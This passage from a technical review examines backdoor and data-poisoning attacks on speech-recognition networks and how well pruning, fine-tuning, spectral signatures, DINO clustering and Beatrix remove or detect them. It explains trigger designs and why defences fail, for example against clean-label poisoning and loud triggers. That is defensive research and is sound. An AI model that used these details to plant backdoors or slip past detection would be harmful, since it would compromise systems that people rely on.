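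*EmoBack* used the Emotional Speech Database, with ten English and ten Chinese speakers, and RAVDESS, a smaller set of recordings by 24 actors. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate reached 98.9% for neutral Chinese speech on ECAPA-TDNN. The rate was much lower on RAVDESS, which had only 1,440 suitable clips.

Pruning only the final convolutional layer had little effect in some early trials, so the pruning tests also covered up to half of the convolutional layers, starting from the last. The tests removed between 10% and 90% of the neurons in each layer. The most useful setting was to prune half of the layers but remove only 10% or 20% of the neurons in each.

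The longer thesis version of *EmoBack* lists six of twelve set-ups (two networks, two languages and three emotions) in which this setting cut the attack success rate substantially while benign accuracy stayed high. The six include all four set-ups with surprise, but only one of the four with neutral speech and one of the four with sad speech. The largest drop was 41.4 percentage points, for surprise on ECAPA-TDNN in English. Before pruning, attacks on that network in English succeeded 82% to 95% of the time, so after that drop roughly 41% to 54% of triggered clips would still have fooled the model.

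The thesis assumes that surprise has distinctive features, which activate a small group of neurons, while neutral and sad speech activate neurons more evenly. To explain its STRIP results, it assumes instead that sadness is distinctive, and it acknowledges that the two assumptions conflict.

The way EmoBack poisons its data could also explain the cases in which benign accuracy fell but attack success didn't. In the English dataset, each of the ten speakers has 350 clips in each of five emotions. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about 1,556 relabelled clips join the target speaker's 1,400 remaining ones. The target then accounts for 19% of the dataset, compared with 9% for each other speaker. According to the thesis, this imbalance could bias the model towards the target regardless of emotion. If a damaged network defaults to its most common label, heavy pruning will ruin benign accuracy while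 triggered clips continue to count as successful attacks. This might also be why removing more neurons from only the last few layers sometimes raised the attack success rate. Counting how often the pruned model gave clean clips the target's label would test the idea.

The thesis describes pruning as the most versatile of the defences tested but leaves fine-tuning to future work, so the published results don't show how well complete fine-pruning works against emotional triggers. Adding fine-tuning could restore enough accuracy to allow heavier pruning. It could also weaken the backdoor directly, particularly if neutral and sad triggers use neurons that are active on ordinary speech.

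### Pitch and timbre triggers

Cai and colleagues tested pruning and fine-tuning separately on PBSM and VSVC, using ResNet-18 and the ten-word dataset. Both attacks started with success rates above 95%. Pruning enough neurons to reduce these rates significantly also sharply reduced benign accuracy. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' "global and complex trigger designs", which they say break the assumption that backdoor and benign neurons are mostly separate.

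For fine-tuning, they used 10% of the clean training clips and half the original learning rate. The attack success rates fell but ended above 45% for both attacks, which they describe as resistant to fine-tuning "to a large extent". If the final rates were close to 45%, fine-tuning had removed about half of the attacks' success, though a backdoor that works nearly half the time is still dangerous. EmoBack's best pruning result left a similar share of triggered clips working, and the paper presents that as promising for defenders.

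Pmeta-TLA, from Huang and colleagues, changes the timbre of part of a word. To make a triggered clip, software converts the speech into a sequence of vectors that describe both the sounds and the speaker. It sorts the vectors into clusters of similar sounds and selects one cluster. It then replaces each vector in that cluster with the average of its closest matches from recordings of a chosen voice, and a vocoder turns the sequence back into audio. There can be at most one cluster for every 300 milliseconds of speech. A 0.9-second word therefore has at most three, so changing one may convert about a third of the word.

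The attacker also controls the training, and uses that control to plant several backdoors with little damage to normal performance. Let g_M be the gradient of the loss on clean speech and g_k the gradient for one backdoor. If the two conflict, meaning that g_k·g_M is negative, the training replaces g_k with

g_k − (g_k·g_M / ‖g_M‖²) g_M

For example, if g_M is (1, 0) and g_k is (−1, 2), the new backdoor gradient is (0, 2). The method removes the first component of g_k because it would have made clean speech recognition worse. The attacker combines this with meta-learning, which trains the model to learn new triggers from fewer examples. After planting three backdoors, Huang and colleagues could add a fourth using 250 to 280 poisoned clips, with a success rate of 97% or more.

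Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two backdoored networks, again with 10% of the clean data. Before fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded on 98.20% of triggered clips with one network and 99.13% with the other. Afterwards, both rates were still above 45%. Pruning lowered attack success and benign accuracy together. Huang and colleagues explain this too by calling the trigger global, even though it changes only part of the word.

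The training procedure, rather than the timbre, could be responsible. Removing conflicts between the backdoor and clean speech might produce weights that further clean training barely changes. Huang and colleagues have versions of the attack with and without this procedure, but they tested the defences only on the full version. Testing them on both would help separate the effect of the timbre from that of the training.

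### Fine-tuning with a penalty on the gradient

Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, designed a repair for backdoored speech-command classifiers. They found that neurons that contribute to a backdoor tend to have larger gradients on clean recordings than neurons that contribute only to normal recognition. Their method fine-tunes the whole network on clean data while penalising large gradients:

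L(θ) + λ‖∇L(θ)‖

Here L is the ordinary loss on clean recordings, θ the weights, and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty covers every weight, so the defender doesn't have to identify the backdoor's neurons.

Minimising this expression exactly would require second derivatives, which are too expensive to compute for a large network. Each training step therefore uses two ordinary gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ at the current weights.
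2. Move a copy of the weights a distance r in the direction of g₁, which raises the loss, and compute the gradient g₂ there.
3. Update the original weights using (1 − α)g₁ + αg₂, where α = λ/r.

Zhou and colleagues set r to 0.05 and α to 0.7. For example, suppose a single weight w is 0.1 and has the loss ½cw², where c measures how sharply the loss curves. If c is 10, g₁ is 1 and g₂ is 1.5, so the combined gradient is 1.35. If c is 1, the combined gradient is 0.135. The penalty adds 0.35 to the gradient in the first case and 0.035 in the second, so it acts more strongly where the loss is steep. The formula doesn't distinguish a steep backdoor neuron from a steep neuron that the network needs for speech, so the benefit depends on the observed difference between them.

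The experiments covered seven attacks. Each attack poisoned 10% of the data, and the defender had 5% of the clean training data. Besides attacks already described, the experiments included Audio BadNets, which places a fixed block in the table of sound features, and DABA, which adds everyday sounds. The table shows the attack success rates after the repair. The numbers in the column headings are the number of words in the dataset.

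| Attack | ResNet, 10 | ResNet, 30 | LSTM, 10 | LSTM, 30 | Small convolutional network, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | 0.21% | 0.12% | 1.85% | 0.12% | 23.17% |
| Audio BadNets | 2.92% | 1.73% | 3.96% | 1.19% | 25.02% |
| DABA | 9.43% | 4.51% | 9.08% | 4.02% | Not tested |
| JingleBack | 15.99% | 28.18% | 6.25% | 7.97% | 48.32% |
| FlowMur | 20.10% | 42.40% | 33.10% | 2.72% | Not tested |

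All the attacks except FlowMur had succeeded on at least 97% of clips before the repair. (The Ultrasonic tone was probably audible here too. Its results for the two networks on 30 words are also identical, including a benign accuracy of 90.02%, so one of them may be a copying error.)

The repair worked best against the tone and the fixed block. JingleBack, which transforms the whole recording, kept a higher success rate than either on every network. Some of its remaining successes may be ordinary errors, because heavy music effects also cause errors in models that have no backdoor.

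FlowMur's results vary the most. On ResNet with 30 words, its success rate was 41.31% before the repair and 42.40% after it, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method is effective against all the attacks. Even before the repair, their copies of FlowMur were weaker than Lan and colleagues' original, which succeeded almost every time.

Zhou and colleagues tested PBSM and VSVC on two other networks. On EAT, which takes the waveform directly, both attacks' success rates ended below 3%, and benign accuracy stayed at about 95%. On KWT, a transformer, the success rates ended at 17.30% and 15.90%, and benign accuracy fell from about 91% to 84%. A pitch or timbre trigger is therefore not always hard to remove. They didn't test the additive attacks on either network, so the results don't show whether a beep would have been easier to remove.

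More clean data helped most against JingleBack. On ResNet with ten words, raising the defender's share of the training data from 5% to 10% lowered JingleBack's success rate from 15.99% to 5.26%, and 40% lowered it to 2.66%. Benign accuracy rose from 89.98% to 95.64%. A company repairing a model it bought is unlikely to have close to 40% of the original training data.

### What the comparisons with older repairs show

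After ordinary fine-tuning on ResNet, without the penalty, Audio BadNets still succeeded on 99.38% of triggered clips and Ultrasonic on 100%, but JingleBack fell from 97.42% to 72.19%. PBSM, VSVC and Pmeta-TLA also lost some of their success in separate fine-tuning tests. So far, ordinary fine-tuning has worked better against triggers that transform speech than against the fixed patterns of Audio BadNets and Ultrasonic.

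A likely reason is that clean recordings contain some high voices, unusual timbres and echoes, all correctly labelled, so training on them partly contradicts a backdoor that responds to similar features. No clean recording contains the attacker's tone, so nothing in the data contradicts that backdoor. The evidence is thin because only three of these attacks went through the same test, and the other experiments used different networks and amounts of data.

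Fine-pruning did very badly in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, even though it includes fine-tuning. With ten words to classify, it reduced ResNet's benign accuracy to between 21% and 45%. On the LSTM, four of the five attacks still succeeded on more than 80% of clips. On EAT, it reduced the success rates of PBSM and VSVC to 0%, but benign accuracy fell to about 10%, roughly what a ten-word classifier would score by giving every clip the same word.

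These figures probably understate what fine-pruning can do. Lan and colleagues could remove about half of the neurons from their networks before benign accuracy fell, and plain fine-tuning kept it above 90% for ResNet. A defender who watched benign accuracy would have stopped pruning long before it reached 21%. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many neurons they removed, so it is hard to tell how much of their method's advantage comes from a poor choice of setting for fine-pruning.

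### Do transformation triggers share neurons with speech?

The usual explanation for failed pruning is that a trigger spread through the recording uses the same neurons as the speech. This is plausible because a network needs to process pitch and timbre to recognise words or speakers. But Cai and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Lan and colleagues all infer shared neurons from the two pruning curves, without measuring what individual neurons do.

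The curves can look as though the clean task and the backdoor share neurons when they don't, because pruning ranks neurons by activity, not importance. A neuron can be active on clean speech without helping to recognise it. If the backdoor relies on such neurons, they will come late in the pruning order, and the defender will remove useful neurons first.

Zhou and colleagues measured the neurons' roles by removing one neuron at a time and recording the change in two losses: the clean loss, for clean recordings with their true labels, and the backdoor loss, for triggered recordings with the attacker's label. If removing a neuron raises only the clean loss, the neuron helps with speech. If it raises only the backdoor loss, the neuron helps with the backdoor. If it raises both losses, the neuron is a hybrid that helps with both.

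They published these measurements for Audio BadNets and found hybrid neurons in the last two convolutional layers. This is direct evidence of sharing, but the Audio BadNets trigger is a fixed block that doesn't transform the recording. They must have sorted the neurons for JingleBack too, because they compare the gradients of each type, but they don't report how many were hybrids. So nobody has shown that transformations lead to more sharing than additive triggers do.

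The gradients support the other explanation too. In both backdoored networks, neurons that helped only the backdoor had large gradients on most clean recordings. In a network like ResNet, a neuron that is inactive on a recording gets no gradient from it, so these neurons must have been active on clean speech. They didn't help to recognise it, but their activity is enough to make fine-pruning fail.

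Removing neurons one at a time can give misleading results. If two neurons do the same job, removing either may change nothing, making both look useless. The sorting also uses zero as its boundary, so a neuron with almost no effect can end up in any group by chance.

A better test would plant a tone trigger in one copy of a network and a pitch-shift trigger in another, with equal success rates. Researchers know the triggers, so they could measure each neuron's importance to the backdoor and remove the most important neurons first. If benign accuracy stayed high with the tone but fell sharply with the pitch shift, that would strongly support the explanation that the pitch-shift backdoor shares neurons with the benign task. If accuracy stayed high with both, pruning's failures would come from ranking neurons by activity, and a better ranking might fix them.

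## Screening training data and internal activations

A defender can compare recordings by the activations they produce across a whole layer, whereas pruning ranks neurons one at a time. Suppose a backdoored network gives the label "left" both to a clip of somebody saying "left" and to a clip of somebody saying "yes" while a beep plays. The network reached the same label from different evidence, so the activations in its later layers should differ between the two clips. The poisoned clips should therefore form a separate group among all the clips labelled "left".

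Developers can use this idea to clean a dataset and retrain the model. Someone who has only the finished model can use it to check incoming recordings, but needs access to the model's activations and some trusted clean speech.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses linear algebra to find the separate group. "Spectral" here refers to a matrix's singular values, not to sound frequencies or spectrograms.

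The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. Each training example x_i then has a representation R(x_i), the list of its activations in one of the later layers. For each label in turn, the defender takes these steps:

1. Average the representations of all the examples with that label to get R̂, and subtract R̂ from each.
2. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the centred representations vary most.
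3. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction: τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂)·v)²
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, taking out 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that could be present.

The defender then trains a new network on the remaining data.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and ten clips are labelled "left". Eight are clean, with two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two are poisoned, both at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and the clips vary most horizontally, so each clip's score is its squared horizontal distance from the average. The poisoned clips score (5 − 1)² = 16, while no clean clip scores above 4. A defender who allows for two poisoned clips removes the three highest-scoring clips, which are the two poisoned ones and a clean one at (−1, 0).

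Suppose the clean clips at (0, 1) and (0, −1) were instead at (0, 6) and (0, −6), as might happen if the second activation responded to differences between speakers. The average stays the same, but the clips now vary most vertically. The poisoned clips score 0 and the outlying clean ones score 36, so the defender discards three clean clips and keeps all the poisoned ones. The defence fails because ordinary variation is now larger than the variation due to the trigger, even though the poisoned clips are no closer to the clean average than before.

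Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this can't happen. Suppose a share ε of the label's examples is poisoned, with ε below one half, and the variance of each group in any direction is at most σ². The method then separates the groups almost completely if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. This condition requires a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24σ when 1% are. The method may also work at shorter distances, but the formula shows why a smaller poisoned group is harder to find.

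On CIFAR10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to the 5,000 of one class, with a coloured pixel or small shape as the trigger. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 remained, but the retrained network labelled only 2.0% of triggered images as the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. This run also had the weakest backdoor, which had succeeded on 74.2% of images before the removal. A network that relies less on the trigger presumably represents it less strongly.

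### When most of a label is poisoned

How well spectral signatures work depends on the share of poisoned clips within a single label, not in the whole dataset. If a dataset has ten equally common words and an attacker relabels 1% of its clips as "left", those clips make up about 9% of the clips with that label.

Suppose that the clean and poisoned clips form two tight groups a distance D apart. Their average lies closer to the larger group, which gives these scores:

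poisoned: ((1 − ε)D)², clean: (εD)²

At ε = 10%, the poisoned clips score 0.81D² and the clean ones 0.01D². At 50%, the scores are equal. Above that, the clean clips score higher, so the defender removes them first.

Attackers who leave the labels correct can easily poison more than half of the target word's clips. The clean-label attacks of Cai and colleagues poisoned 9% of a ten-word dataset, all in the target word, or roughly nine tenths of that word's clips. The attack using FlowMur, the very quiet computer-tuned sound, poisoned 70% of the target word's clips. At that share, spectral signatures would give the clean clips scores more than five times as high as the poisoned ones. This is a prediction, because Lan and colleagues didn't run spectral signatures on FlowMur.

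### Clustering speech without the labels

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested data screening on speech in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System*. They divided the Speech Commands dataset into ten command words, a class for silence and background noise, and a class of other words that held 53,534 of the 85,511 training clips. The attack took a tenth of the clips in the other-words class, added a clap at 10% of its original volume to the start of each, and relabelled them "left".

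Their defence uses DINO, short for "distillation with no labels". DINO gives two networks, a student and a teacher, differently distorted versions of the same clip. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Neither network receives the labels, so the attacker's relabelling can't affect what they learn.

Thebaud and colleagues trained DINO on the poisoned dataset and sorted the resulting representations into 1,000 clusters, averaging about 86 clips each. In each cluster, they kept only the clips with the most common label. They then used linear discriminant analysis on the remaining clips to find the directions that best separate the labels, and clustered the full dataset again along those directions.

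A relabelled clip of somebody saying "house" still sounds like "house". If DINO places it among other clips of that word, most of its neighbours have the correct label and outvote its wrong one. But a classifier trained on the poisoned labels learns to classify the clip as "left".

The table compares this defence with earlier methods and with a perfect filter, which removes exactly the poisoned clips. Activation clustering groups the activations in the backdoored classifier's last layer.

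| Screening method | Attack success rate | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Random removal | 99.51% | 29.78% | 30.04% |
| Activation clustering | 99.26% | 4.23% | 24.39% |
| Spectral signatures | 99.51% | 70.27% | 43.29% |
| DINO, clustered once | 1.72% | 99.57% | 7.42% |
| DINO, clustered twice | 0.25% | 99.72% | 5.50% |
| Perfect filter | 0.25% | 100% | 0% |

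DINO with two rounds of clustering matched the perfect filter's attack success rate. But it also discarded clean clips, which reduced the retrained classifier's accuracy to 91.37%, compared with 94.89% after perfect filtering. The discarded clips may have been unusual pronunciations that the classifier needed in its training data.

Spectral signatures removed most of the poisoned clips, but the attack still worked because about 1,600 remained. In this dataset a few dozen were enough for a high success rate, so a screening method that finds 70% of the poisoned clips gives almost no protection.

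Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the two earlier methods struggled because they suit lower poisoning rates, and because a quiet sound laid over speech differs from a patch that replaces part of an image. The class sizes support the first explanation. The attack produced 5,407 poisoned clips labelled "left", compared with 3,577 real ones, so about 60% of the clips with that label were poisoned. Activation clustering would have removed the real clips if it treated the smaller group as poison. The test used both a new trigger and a much higher poisoning rate than the image experiments, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

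DINO's majority vote depends on how much of the source class is relabelled. The attack relabelled only a tenth of it, so most of a relabelled clip's neighbours still had correct labels, even though poisoned clips made up most of the target label. The defence also worked when the source was the word "no", which has 3,130 clips. A tenth of those is only about 8% of the clips labelled "left", and the attack success rate again fell to 0.25%. If the attacker relabelled most clips of a word, the correctly labelled clips would be outvoted.

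### A louder clap

The defence's success also depended on the trigger. In these tests the source class, the target label and the share relabelled stayed the same.

| Trigger | Volume | Poisoned clips removed | Attack success rate after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clap | 2% | 99.82% | 0.49% |
| Clap | 10% | 99.72% | 0.25% |
| Clap | 50% | 0.02% | 99.51% |
| Whistle | 10% | 99.82% | 1.23% |
| Music throughout the clip | 10% | 98.61% | 20.83% |
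| Dog bark | 10% | 97.56% | 22.06% |

With the clap at half volume, the defence failed, and the filter caught about one poisoned clip out of 5,407. DINO probably grouped these clips by the clap, which had become their most prominent shared feature. Every clip with a clap was labelled "left", so "left" won the vote in those clusters.

The music and bark results again show that an attack needs few poisoned clips. Screening left about 75 clips with music and 132 with the bark, and each attack still succeeded about a fifth of the time. But small differences between the success rates mean little. When Thebaud and colleagues trained on ten different selections, each with 54 poisoned clips left in, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points.

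Every trigger in these tests was an added sound. If the trigger were a transformation of the clip instead, the outcome should depend on whether DINO learns to ignore the change or to group clips by it. DINO's training distorts each clip with noise and room echo, which should teach it to ignore both. A room trigger might therefore leave the relabelled clips among other clips of the same word, where the vote would expose them. A timbre trigger could behave like the loud clap, because the speech version of DINO was first designed to represent speakers. Clips converted to one person's voice might form their own clusters, all labelled "left".

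The defence also treats every label as suspect. Since most discarded clips came from the attacked label, Thebaud and colleagues tried removing clips from that label alone, which cut the loss of clean data from 5.50% to 0.26%. But when "no" was the source, the poisoned clips were so few that the filter picked the wrong label, and the attack still succeeded 97.53% of the time.

### Why correct labels defeat the vote

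The vote exposes clips whose labels don't match how they sound. A clean-label attack creates no such mismatch. The clip and its neighbours all contain the word "left", and the clip's label is "left", so the filter keeps it whether or not DINO detects the trigger. Thebaud and colleagues designed their method for altered labels and tested it only on those.

Clean-label attacks also remove some of the evidence that spectral signatures use, though less completely. When the attacker relabels a clip of "yes" as "left", it differs from the clean clips of "left" in both the trigger and the spoken word. With correct labels, only the trigger differs, so the poisoned and clean clips should lie closer together. The attacker also usually has to poison a much larger share of the clips with the target label, which can reverse the scores. Either change could explain a failure on a clean-label attack, and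 testing both kinds of labelling at the same poisoning rate would separate their effects.

### Spectral signatures on an echo and a partial change of voice

The trigger family may also matter, but the evidence on transformations is hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues tested spectral signatures on commands poisoned with TrojanRoom, the defence removed far fewer poisoned clips than random removal would have. The poisoned clips must have been unusually close to the average in the main direction. That would happen if ordinary differences between clips determined that direction, as in the second version of the two-activation example, or if most of the clips with the target label were poisoned.

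Huang and colleagues tested Pmeta-TLA, which changes the timbre of part of a word, against spectral signatures on two backdoored networks. They scored 50 clean and 50 poisoned clips. The poisoned clips often scored higher, but only slightly, and they conclude that the attack can withstand this defence to some degree.

The poisoning rate doesn't obviously explain this result. Pmeta-TLA changes the labels, and its attacks on these two networks used 350 or 450 poisoned clips per backdoor. If the ten words are equally common in the 65,000 recordings, that is about 5% to 7% of each target label. Tran and colleagues had good results on images at similar rates. The timbre trigger could explain the difference, but the attacker also controls how a Pmeta-TLA network trains, and this training may bring the two groups closer together.

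The test itself could also be responsible for the small gap. The formula for two tight groups gives clean and poisoned clips equal scores when there are equally many of each, however far apart the groups lie. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether they computed the average and main direction from the 100 test clips or from the whole training set. If they used the test clips, even a perfectly separated backdoor could have produced a small gap. If they used the training set, the result is better evidence that the trigger is hard to find.

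### Beatrix and the correlations between activations

The spectral signatures method checks for a shift in the average representation. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed a detector for image triggers that differ from one input to the next. With these triggers, the averages of clean and poisoned examples may barely differ, so Beatrix also examines which activations are strong at the same time.

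A convolutional layer has several channels, each of which responds to one pattern at many positions. If v is a table with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ, so that G_ij = Σ_k v_ik v_jk

Each entry multiplies two channels position by position and adds the results. Suppose that on clean speech, channel A has activations (2, 0, 2, 0) and channel B has (0, 2, 0, 2). The two are never active at the same position, so their entry, G_AB, is 0. If a trigger changes B to (2, 0, 2, 0), both channels still average 1, but G_AB rises to 8.

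Beatrix also computes versions after raising the activations to a higher power, which gives the strongest ones more weight. For every entry, it calculates the median m over trusted clean examples of the predicted label, and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from m. Values within ten deviations of m count as normal. If m is 4 and the deviation is 0.2, the normal range is 2 to 6, and a value of 9 gives that entry a score of (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5. The final suspicion score is the average over all entries.

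A second stage looks for the attacked label. For each label, it splits the examples that received that label into a suspicious set and a normal set and measures how much their distributions differ. A label whose difference is far from the median for all labels gets a high anomaly index, and the stage flags a label as attacked if its index is at least e², about 7.4.

Ma and colleagues used 30 clean images per class, but the method still identified the attacked class with only eight per class. It also worked when up to five of the 30 images were poisoned.

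### Beatrix on whistles and FlowMur

Lan and colleagues ran Beatrix on FlowMur and on the whistles they used for comparison. Beatrix identified the target label for whistles at both fixed and random positions, on Speech Commands and on the Persian football terms. It also identified FlowMur's target label on the football terms but missed it on Speech Commands.

These were all clean-label attacks, so correct labels don't defeat Beatrix the way they defeat DINO's vote. Beatrix compares each input with trusted examples and doesn't depend on most of the training set being clean. A mismatch that appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor can also help Beatrix. In the poisoned training clips, the spoken word is "left", but the attacker later plays the trigger while somebody says "yes". The network then outputs "left" for a clip whose activations may still contain traces of "yes".

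Beatrix may have missed FlowMur on Speech Commands because FlowMur's trigger is much quieter than a whistle and tuned by computer. Either property could make the trigger's effect on the activations harder to detect. The strength of the backdoor doesn't explain the miss, since FlowMur almost always succeeded on that dataset, while the whistles that Beatrix caught were much weaker attacks. The trigger family and poisoning rate don't explain it either, because all three attacks add a sound to the speech and use the same poisoning rate by default.

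But FlowMur was equally quiet relative to the speech in the football recordings, where Beatrix detected it. Those recordings are noisier, the trigger lasts 0.625 seconds instead of 0.5, and there are eight labels instead of ten. With so few labels, the median and typical spread used to compute the anomaly index are rough estimates, so a borderline case could fall on either side of the threshold by chance. Lan and colleagues describe Beatrix's performance on FlowMur as unstable.

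They didn't test Beatrix on a transformation trigger. It might detect one well, because it uses Gram matrices, which researchers use to capture the style of an image, such as its texture, and a change of timbre or echo is a change of style. But ordinary speakers and rooms also differ in style, and Beatrix accepts a wider range as normal when the trusted recordings vary more.
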